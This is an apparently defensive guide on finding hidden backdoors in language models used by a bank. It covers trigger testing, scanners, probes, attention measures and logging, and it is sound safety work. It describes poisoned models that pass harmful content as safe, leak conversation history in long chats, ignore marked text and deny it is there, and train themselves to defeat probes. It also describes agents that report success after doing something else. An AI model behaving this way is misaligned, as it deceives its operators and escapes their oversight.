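| Name | Payments to several charities, companies or public figures |
| Language | English and Polish |
| Format | An ordinary question, a form and a block of code |
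| Topic | The same transfer for rent and for a medical bill |
| Length | The request alone and after 20 turns of harmless conversation |
| Position | A payee's name at the beginning, in the middle and at the end |

The bank should run the comparisons with its real system prompt and tools, since the trigger might be something in the prompt, such as the bank's own name. Testing the model without that prompt would then leave out a trigger that is present in every live request.

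### Why nobody can try everything

If each of these seven conditions has 20 possible values, changing one at a time takes only 140 versions of a request, but trying every combination takes 20⁷, or 1.28 billion. Combinations matter because a backdoor can require several conditions at once. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect a capable attacker to consider requiring several so that the backdoor stays dormant during the developer's tests. For example, the backdoor might require both a sign that the code is American and the name of a particular company.

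In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that needed both a rare word and an input above a certain length. After training designed to enforce both conditions, the word alone had almost no effect in short inputs. A tester who started from a short request and changed one condition at a time would have missed the backdoor.

The bank can still test every pair of values without trying all 1.28 billion versions. The seven conditions have 8,400 such pairs, and each version of a request contains 21 of them. In theory, 400 well-chosen versions could include every pair, though in practice the bank would need somewhat more. This works only for values on the bank's list. If the trigger is an unknown phrase, the list would have to cover the whole vocabulary, and 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs.

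Another approach is to feed a model's output back to it as the next input, so that the conversation drifts into subjects the tester didn't choose. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this activated backdoors in five of six models, while repeating the original prompts ten times activated them in only one. The method takes little effort and doesn't require a guess about the trigger, but the tester can't control which conditions it reaches.

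### ToxScreen's 800 poisoned models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of trigger-finding methods in this area. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who can inspect the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model and knows nothing about the trigger.

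Each backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or speak negatively about one person. The trigger was a single word, a phrase giving the year, a group of related names, a style of slang, or a certain person as the topic of conversation. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, but sometimes 1% or 5%. For every combination, Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched model on the same data without the poison.

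The table gives the untriggered rate and then the triggered rate for the strongest backdoor of each kind, as percentages:

| Unwanted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 11, 38 | 13, 22 | 1, 64 | 23, 82 | 45, 79 | 0, 40 |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 13, 100 | 1, 100 | 14, 100 | 1, 15 | 0, 70 | 8, 96 |
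| Very negative tone | 2, 83 | 1, 85 | 2, 5 | 1, 71 | 3, 75 | 1, 8 |
| Negative about one person | 0, 95 | 0, 63 | 3, 92 | 0, 97 | 0, 55 | 0, 100 |

The second row is most relevant to guardrails. With the trigger present, three of the six safety classifiers passed every harmful message, and a fourth, the 70-billion-parameter one, passed 96%. Without the trigger, none passed more than 14%. A paired test with the trigger word would expose any of these four after a few messages.

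Some of the poisonings failed. The backdoor meant to produce a negative tone hardly worked in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but it worked well in the 8-billion and 12-billion ones, so size doesn't explain the failures. If a detection method finds no trigger in a model where the backdoor hardly works, the method isn't necessarily bad, because there is little to find.

### Recognising a trigger is easier than discovering one

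The most successful method in ToxScreen was also the simplest. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the pool, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a real trigger often stands out once someone tests it, but not that a defender would have thought to test it, because the researchers put the trigger into the pool themselves. They also inserted the candidates at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary at several positions, which would require generating millions of replies, but a longer phrase might never enter the pool.

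Even with the trigger in the pool, the ranking sometimes failed because other tokens worked too. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger ranked only 23rd in their OLMo safety classifier and 345th in their Qwen model that should refuse harmful requests. It ranked first in the Qwen safety classifier, but that rank was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed the label from unsafe to safe. A tester who tried only the planted word would have missed that the effect was not specific to it, which is another reason to include controls.

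Three gradient-based methods never found a planted trigger. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would affect the output, so these methods can use it to search for text that produces the unwanted behaviour. They found such text, but it consisted of general-purpose jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

Participants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had the same difficulty, even though the organisers told them which outputs the backdoors produced. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best search scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the models produce those outputs, but only 0.167 for matching the planted triggers. Randomly chosen sentences scored 0.14 for matching because they shared a few words with the triggers. Finding text that causes bad behaviour is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted a trigger.

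*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification step. It retests each candidate trigger with prompts that keep the same meaning, to separate real triggers from strings that look like them.

Hughes and colleagues separate the two with a measurement inside the model. For an attack on refusals, they first measure how active the model's internal signal for refusing is. They then calculate σ₁, which measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the model's parameters on that signal. (It is the largest singular value of a matrix of mixed second derivatives, so they call this a curvature measure.) For each candidate *c*, they compute

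ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

The idea is that a trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁ and therefore the ratio. In their results, most planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, while most of the jailbreak-like tokens were above 0.80. The ratio is useful for checking a shortlist of possible triggers, but someone still has to put the real trigger on the list. The threshold is also unsettled, since their description of the method sets it at 0.70 instead of 0.80.

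### Side effects a defender might notice

Backdoors in ToxScreen did little damage to general ability. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the matched clean model's. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone or its attitude to one person raised it.

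Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering, but they could recognise one only because they had trained a clean model on the same data, which the defender they describe doesn't have. The bank could compare a fine-tuned model with the version it started from, but ordinary fine-tuning can also change the score. A normal score doesn't show that a model is safe either, since the recipe model that gave harmful answers about fishing trips scored as well on TruthfulQA as the original GPT-4o.

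Unusual openness to jailbreaks is an easier warning sign to use, because the bank can set an absolute limit on the share of harmful requests a model complies with. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens in the pool each made it comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. A Gemma model in the table complied with 45% without any trigger. The bank should reject both models even if it can't find a backdoor.

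An attacker may be able to reduce the side effects. Hughes and colleagues tried training models to stay close to the original when the trigger was absent. Backdoors for a negative tone survived this in most of the smaller models, with the tone appearing on average about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Backdoors for refusals weakened, and the trigger produced a refusal only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary poisoning. All the 8-billion-parameter models became so bad at general tasks that any benchmark would have revealed the damage.

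Some backdoors can also be triggered by related words. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this behavior, up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned examples. A defender who tried the name of any prominent American politician would probably have found this backdoor. This is a reason to test a few members of many categories before testing many members of one.

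### Triggers without a fixed phrase

That advice fails if the attacker has trained the backdoor to be more selective. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. A version trained without counterexamples was triggered by other politicians 19% of the time, mostly by ones similar to the favoured politician.

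Auditors who used fixed sets of prompts never exposed the behaviour without knowing which politician to ask about, even if they knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician's name, their best method succeeded 17% of the time.

Swapping the politician's name provides a control within the same model. With full information, the fixed prompts brought out the behaviour 18% of the time for the favoured politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Without a control, the auditors could have accused a model that had not been poisoned. In another test with full information, an automated auditor drew apparently loyal behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, and from the original model without that training in 70%.

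Deployed models can also be biased towards a person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The bank could test for similar bias by asking the system about the same complaint or loan application under many names. Sensible names to start with are those of people who might gain from influencing the system, including executives at the bank and its supplier.

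Format can work as a trigger too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary conversations and 20% insecure code. Across their general questions, the share of harmful answers stayed below 0.4%. When the system prompt asked for answers in a code template, the share rose to 22.3%. The researchers hadn't chosen the template as a trigger, but it acted as one because it resembled the insecure code in the training data. A bank that asks a model for answers in a structured format should therefore run its safety tests in that format.

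A trigger based on length is harder to notice because every word in the input can be harmless. Wen and colleagues trained a model to send a user's conversation history to an outsider once the conversation became long enough. It attempted this in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens, 37% with 500 to 700, and 78% with more than 700. A test made up of single questions would almost always miss this behavior.

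Wen and colleagues recommend testing inputs with the same meaning at different lengths. The bank could place the same request after 2, 10 and 40 turns of ordinary conversation. It should also keep the length constant when it varies anything else. One detection method mixes about 60 tokens of random text into each input. It missed a length trigger of 90 tokens when the original input was very short, but detected it when the added text pushed the input past 90 tokens. A tester who didn't control the length might have concluded that the added words were the trigger.

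A trigger can also be a situation that the model recognises. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can distinguish past events from events after their training, and that simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could do so with 90% accuracy. A backdoor could stay inactive until the model sees news that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Typing a future date into a prompt may not activate such a backdoor, because the model may respond to the events rather than the date. The bank can repeat its paired tests every few months with recent headlines in one version and old ones in the other.

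Reading all the training data may not reveal the triggers. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year the first film came out, the model adopted the murderous goals of the original character. Neither the year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

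### Would an attacker choose triggers like these?

Most experiments use simple triggers because they are easy to measure. ToxScreen's single-token trigger was the word "pls", which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably avoid because some real customers type it every day. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors aren't the most worrying kind, and that a trigger based on the model's awareness of its situation would be much harder to defend against.

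An attacker's choice of trigger depends on whom they want to harm. If the victims are customers who know nothing about the backdoor, the trigger has to occur naturally in their conversations. The attacker might use a company's name, a type of code or a long conversation, all of which the bank can include in its tests. Experiments with triggers based on Linux code, politicians and input length resemble this kind of attack fairly well, although they used smaller models than the leading ones.

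An attacker who can add text to the model's input has more freedom to choose a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe spies inside companies who insert a random passphrase into files that a poisoned coding model will read. The passphrase needn't relate to the business, so a list of realistic contexts won't include it. There are about 95 quadrillion possible passphrases of 12 lower-case letters.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), an agenda from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that outside testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models, in a note that its author calls rough. Lamerton and Roger's later results make that look optimistic for narrow loyalties, at least when the auditor doesn't know who benefits. Forethought also lists an open research question about loyalties that need a password: whether a defender who can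 examine the model's internals could reliably detect one without knowing the password.

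## Look for hidden triggers inside the model

A paired test can confirm a trigger only after someone has thought of it. A defender with the model's weights can also search for triggers in the text the model has memorised and in how its internal activity changes between inputs.

The bank can't examine the model behind its assistant, because the supplier runs it on its own servers and returns only the replies. Most customers of closed models can likewise only ask the supplier what it has checked. But if the bank's judge or guardrail is an open model, such as Llama Guard 4, the bank can download and examine it, and so can the website that distributes it.

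### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for someone who has a model's files but doesn't know the trigger. The scanner only runs the model and doesn't train it or calculate gradients. It works in four steps.

The scanner first extracts text that the model memorised in training. Chat models learn from examples in a fixed format, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. If the scanner sends only that marker, the model continues with whatever tended to follow it in training, and sometimes reproduces a whole example. The scanner does this 510 times and varies the outputs by changing the settings that control how the model chooses tokens.

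Poisoned models seem to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of a small model, Phi-4-mini, and matched each output with the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. A likely reason is that the poisoned examples resemble one another, so the model trains on the same trigger repeatedly.

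In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It breaks the outputs into pieces of four to six characters, groups outputs that have similar pieces, and keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins pieces that overlap. If the trigger were the charity name "Harbour Lights", the pieces "Harbou", "our Li" and "Lights" would join to form it. The scanner continues with only the largest group.

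In the third step, the scanner cuts the joined text into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It adds each candidate to the start of a few simple questions and measures three signals.

- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In an ordinary prompt, later words draw on earlier ones throughout. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. On a grid of all the tokens, this looks like two separate triangles. The scanner calculates the average attention from the question to the candidate, and a low value is suspicious.
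- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. A trigger that always produces the same reply makes the entropy collapse.
- **Divergence** measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal reply. The scanner records the model's reply to the question alone, then calculates how probable that reply would be with the candidate in front. If the average log probability of its tokens falls from −0.7 to −7, the candidate has changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

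The scanner combines the signals into one score for each candidate *x*, averaged over the questions:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log probability of the normal reply)

The three Greek letters are fixed weights. The log probability becomes more negative as the reply diverges, so a low value is suspicious in all three parts of the score. The entropy part also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these would lower the entropy without being triggers.

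The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 other questions and measures how similar the replies are. Replies to unrelated questions should differ, so if a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner reports one if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

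This last step weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the bank's model recommends a fraudulent payment service after the trigger, but words each recommendation differently. The replies might not be similar enough to raise an alarm, and a test for insecure code wouldn't catch them. The bank would need a third test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say a user could design one, but the bank would have to know what to look for.

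### Partial triggers often work

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected some of the tokens from triggers and counted how often these fragments activated the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Fragments also often worked in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, especially when they contained three or more tokens. They worked less often in Phi-4-mini. The researchers found no clear relationship between how often fragments worked and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

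Part of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, as related names did for some of the backdoors in ToxScreen. A search therefore doesn't have to find the exact trigger, unless the attacker has trained the backdoor to be more selective.

A string can trigger bad behavior without being part of the planted trigger. For one model that wrote insecure code, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but it could also be text that makes any model write worse code, much like the general-purpose jailbreaks that gradient searches found in ToxScreen. Testing the string on the original, unpoisoned model would help distinguish between these explanations.

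### How often the scanner succeeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and got the other two from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

| Backdoor | Model | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
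| Fixed output | Llama, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 backdoors that produced insecure code. The first figure is limited evidence about other fixed-output backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger, the DEPLOYMENT marker from *Sleeper Agents*, and the same reply. They differed in the underlying model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The second figure comes from so few models that the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

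Two other scanners did worse on the fixed-output models. BAIT, which is designed to reconstruct the attacker's output from the model's token probabilities, found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three of the model families but didn't finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models. ICLScan found 0% to 67% of the backdoors, even when the researchers gave it the exact words the backdoor produced.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation used earlier for known-bad tests, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

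The false-positive rate matters most to someone who scans many models. Suppose a website scans 1,000 models, one of which is poisoned, and the false-positive rate is 5%. The scanner would probably find the poisoned model, but it would also flag about 50 clean ones. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so the website can run a paired test on the flagged models before it accuses anyone.

When the scanner misses a poisoned model, its results look like those for a clean one. In the five fixed-output models it missed, none of its candidate triggers changed the model's behaviour. In some cases the scanner had failed to separate the trigger from the memorised text, and in others the trigger was not among the ten best candidates.

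### Backdoors outside the scanner's range

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same reply. It may miss other types, such as triggers a developer inserts to recognise copies of its own model. The company hasn't tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it with other defences.

The scanner also needs a trigger that it can extract as text. The AISLE backdoor that responded to Linux code had no fixed trigger phrase, and a backdoor that responds to the length of a conversation has no trigger words. Someone who read the memorised examples might still notice the unwanted behaviour, but the scanner wouldn't assemble a working trigger from them.

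How the backdoor got into the model matters too. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume it came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. They didn't test poisoning in pretraining, where the poisoned text is a tiny part of a much larger dataset and later training may make it harder to extract. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), other Microsoft researchers have since shown that small changes to a model can implant a backdoor without retraining. A model altered that way may have no poisoned examples to leak.

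### How a trigger produces its response

The scanner's attention signal suggests that a model handles a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, but other research has found that the response to the trigger can come from ordinary parts of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in pretraining. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another three make them switch to German.

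The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, three Latin words of similar length that do nothing. They then replaced the activity of one component with its average activity when the real trigger was present. If *y* is the first token of the French text, the effect of the component is

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the component replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

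A large value means this component carries much of the information that separates the real trigger from the fake one. The components were attention heads, the small units that carry out attention in each layer. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest effects for each trigger. They made similar lists for ordinary language by comparing prompts already in French or German with prompts in English.

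The lists for the trigger and for ordinary language shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, whereas the overlap expected by chance was far less than one. The triggers therefore seem to work partly by activating heads the model already uses to choose a language. A detector that looks for unusual components or activity could miss such a backdoor, and removing the shared heads could damage the model's normal use of languages.

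These results are consistent with the scanner's attention signal, which concerns how a prompt draws on the trigger, not which heads produce the reply. But the signal may be weaker for a backdoor like this one, because a model that switches to French also has to continue the original text. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, the signal was clearest when the reply ignored the question and fainter when the model had to write code that answered it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

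In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026), several of the same researchers looked for smaller parts of the mechanism. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that were active after a trigger but not in ordinary text or translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply represents French could have looked like part of the backdoor.

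In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. These features appeared in the attention output, in the layer's other main component and in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. But only features in the residual stream gave much control over the response. Switching off a set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. One feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but switching off the features selected there had no effect, and activating them produced French for only 1% of ordinary prompts.

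A feature can therefore help a defender detect a trigger even if removing that feature doesn't repair the model. How well the features controlled the reply language also differed between languages. In the same part of the model, switching off residual-stream features reduced German replies from 92% to zero, but activating them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

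An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have a harder time. When the researchers trained the autoencoders on text without the triggers, they still found features that responded to the triggers, but only by running triggered prompts. They also found features that made the model write French or German over 90% of the time without a trigger. An auditor who found one of these would learn only that the model can write in another language.

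### Compare the model with a reference

An auditor can compare the model's internal activity with that of a reference model. If the bank fine-tuned an open model, for example, it can run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs and look for components whose activity differs between the two versions much more on some inputs than on others.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, which makes poisoning harder to detect. An earlier study compared clean and poisoned versions of a Qwen model and found that their attention differed in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this kind of comparison does not separate the trigger's mechanism from other effects of the poisoned training. They instead compared real and fake triggers within one model, but that requires knowing the trigger.

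Some models are also meant to differ from their originals. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and all have different weights from their originals. If an uploader had also added a backdoor, a simple comparison of the weights would show a change that the user already expected.

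LoRA adapters are easier to compare because each one is a separate file containing all the numbers that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a known model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares the weights of a new adapter with those of a collection of clean ones. In a test on 500 adapters, the method was correct 97% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 2%. Because it examines the weights, it doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger. But a clean adapter may look suspicious if the collection has nothing like it.

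CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them. CrowdStrike sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in how the risk is assessed. Whatever detection method it uses, the bank should keep the adapter as a separate file, because once someone merges it into a larger model, the bank can recover the exact change only if it also has the correct original model.

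### Probes and what followed them

In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described a simple detector that uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, MacDiarmid and colleagues asked a backdoored model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded the difference in its activity between the answers "yes" and "no". They then measured how far the model's activity on other prompts pointed in the same direction. This measurement almost perfectly separated prompts that activated the backdoor from those that didn't.

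Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a probe can't detect a backdoor until a prompt activates it. The probe could raise an alarm when a trigger appears during use, but it doesn't help an auditor find the trigger beforehand.

The direction that detects a backdoor also seems to be a poor way to switch it off. Harabor and colleagues tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activity along a direction built from the six questions in the Anthropic post. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The result agrees with Antoun and colleagues' finding that detection and control are different tasks, but it doesn't show that the probes fail as detectors.

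### What each level of access reveals

In October, *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) showed that an attacker can train a model to defeat probes. The paper studies a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two chosen markers. The model leaves the text out of summaries, answers questions as though it were absent and denies that it is there. This would be especially dangerous in a model used as a judge or guardrail, where "nothing to report" is an ordinary reply.

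In one test, the original and backdoored versions of an 80-billion-parameter coding model reviewed 18 files, each with a vulnerability between the markers. The original flagged all 18 and the backdoored version flagged eight. A copy of the original that Russinovich had prevented from reading the marked code also flagged eight. The backdoored version's eight flags were not always real detections, since a model that can't read part of a function may flag the gap or guess at the fault.

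What an auditor can find depends on access to the model and knowledge of the markers:

| | Auditor knows or suspects the markers | Auditor doesn't know the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A few questions about marked facts expose the backdoor | No measurable sign |
| Weights and internal activity | Probes or attention measurements expose it | A shortlist that includes the markers works, but a blind search fails |

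The test in the first cell requires no special skill. Russinovich put eight facts between the markers and asked the models about each one. Ordinary models recalled all eight, and the backdoored model recalled none. If the bank suspects a particular marker, it can run this test even on a closed model.

With access to the weights, Russinovich trained probes to read the ignored text from the model's internal activity. On two simpler versions of the backdoor, the probes were correct 57% and 79% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so the model still represented the text even when its output stated that the text was absent. He then trained stronger versions to defeat the probes, using six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy fell to between 2.2% and 4.5% at the point where the model answers.

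These stronger versions left a different sign. Russinovich measured how much each model attended to the marked passage when processing later text, and divided that by its attention to an equally long passage just before the marked one. This ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the original models and between 0.0002 and 0.43 in the six backdoored ones. Benchmarks would have been less useful, since five of the six backdoored models lost no more than 1.6 points on any of the three he ran.

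The attention measurement can also miss a backdoor. One of the models with a simpler backdoor had a ratio of 1.01, which is within the range for clean models, although its original version had a ratio of 1.60. An auditor without the original for comparison would have needed a probe to catch the backdoor.

Russinovich also tried to build backdoors that would pass both checks. In the most careful attempt, the ratio returned to 1.20, but the model recalled 97% of the marked facts, so hardly any of the backdoor remained. The same attempt on another model produced a normal ratio and 71% recall, preserving a little more of the backdoor. He doesn't claim that a better attack is impossible.

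When the auditor doesn't know the markers, the result resembles ToxScreen's. Russinovich measured the attention ratio for 192 possible pairs of markers, and the real pair had the lowest ratio in every backdoored model he screened. In one model, its ratio was about 0.40, and the next lowest was 1.43. But an automatic search that constructed markers from random starting points never found the real pair. Most wrong guesses looked equally normal, so the results didn't show which guesses were closer. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem when the model leaks the trigger, because the leaked text provides a shortlist to test.

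### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these methods rely on traces that a backdoor happens to leave. But in 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

One of their proofs covers any classifier, but only if the tester sees only its outputs. The trigger is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the key can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But someone with the model's files might notice the part that checks signatures.

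Another proof holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers two much simpler types of model. These have one layer of random numbers, and training adjusts only how the model combines that layer's outputs. A dishonest developer draws the random numbers from a subtly altered distribution and keeps the alteration secret. To detect this, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For models called random Fourier features, the problem is a version of learning with errors, which also underlies some modern cryptography. For simple neural networks with random weights, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

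The proofs rule out a test that works on every possible model, so a clean result from any scanner can't guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger. But both proofs assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. They don't show that a language model poisoned with a few hundred documents is undetectable, and the scanner's results show that some poisoned language models can be detected.

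In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the result by showing that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a deep neural network, even from someone with its weights, if the developer scrambled the network before releasing it. Their proof requires a very strong form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which was then far too slow for real networks. The proof does not cover models released without scrambling.

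In the same year, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked whether a defender could at least recognise the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, they assumed that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples, but not for the class of all reasonably small programs if strong obfuscation is possible. Large language models are much closer to general programs than to the simple functions that they proved can be defended.

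It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The defender corrects the suspect model's answer to an input by using its answers to many other inputs, so a trigger in the original input loses its effect. No such rule is known for the replies of a bank's assistant.

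## Watch live behaviour for a trigger that fires

Tests before deployment miss a backdoor when nobody thinks of its trigger. In live use, an attacker or an unsuspecting customer supplies the trigger, so the bank no longer has to guess it. If the bank records the request and everything the assistant did in response, its logs will contain both the trigger and the bad behaviour. But the backdoor may have harmed a customer by then, so the bank still needs the earlier tests.

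### Record what the system does

Suppose the bank gives its assistant tools to look up accounts, add payees and send messages. This makes the assistant an agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing replies. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, a backdoor can affect an agent's plans, tool calls, commands, memory and handling of data. The bank should therefore record much more than the replies:

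| What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | What the assistant actually did |
| Tool calls and commands | Those that similar requests normally need |
| Network destinations | A list of approved addresses |
| Data read or sent | The account of the customer who is logged in |
| Changes to memory | What the customer asked the assistant to remember |
| Final outcome | What the customer asked for |

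Evidence of the outcome should come from outside the agent, such as from the payment system, because the agent can report success after doing something else. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which a shopping agent bought the wrong item while appearing to complete the order. One of their attacks on coding agents succeeded in 86.5% of triggered runs with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent still passed 85.4% of its coding tasks under this attack, compared with 75.8% without any attack.

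Most of these attacks altered an agent's plans, memory or tools rather than its training, but investigating either kind requires the same records. Feng and colleagues' software logs the plan, the retrieved memory and the tool's result at every step, so an investigator can see where a trigger entered and which later steps it affected.

### How long random review takes

Suppose the assistant answers 1 million requests a day, and the trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000, or ten a day. If reviewers read a random 1% of the outputs, they will meet an average of 0.1 triggered cases a day, or one every ten days. The probability that they meet at least one in *d* days is about

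1 − e^(−0.1 × d)

The chance that reviewers have read at least one triggered output is 63% after ten days and reaches 95% after about 30. By then, the assistant will have answered around 300 triggered requests and the reviewers will have read 300,000 outputs. At a minute per output, the reading would take about 21 people working eight hours a day.

More generally, let *N* be the number of requests a day, *q* the share that contain the trigger and *s* the share that reviewers read. Let *r* be the chance that a triggered output misbehaves and the reviewer recognises it. Then

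days for a 95% chance = 3 / (N × q × s × r)

The 30-day estimate applies only if *r* is 1. If reviewers recognise only half of the triggered cases, they will need 60 days. If the assistant leaks data through a tool but writes a perfect reply, reviewers who see only the reply may never notice the leak. The bank should keep its logs for longer than it expects detection to take, so it can look for earlier cases.

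A smaller company with 10,000 requests a day and the same shares would need 3,000 days, or about eight years. Even if it read every output, it would need 30 days, because the trigger would occur only once every ten days.

### Check every consequential action

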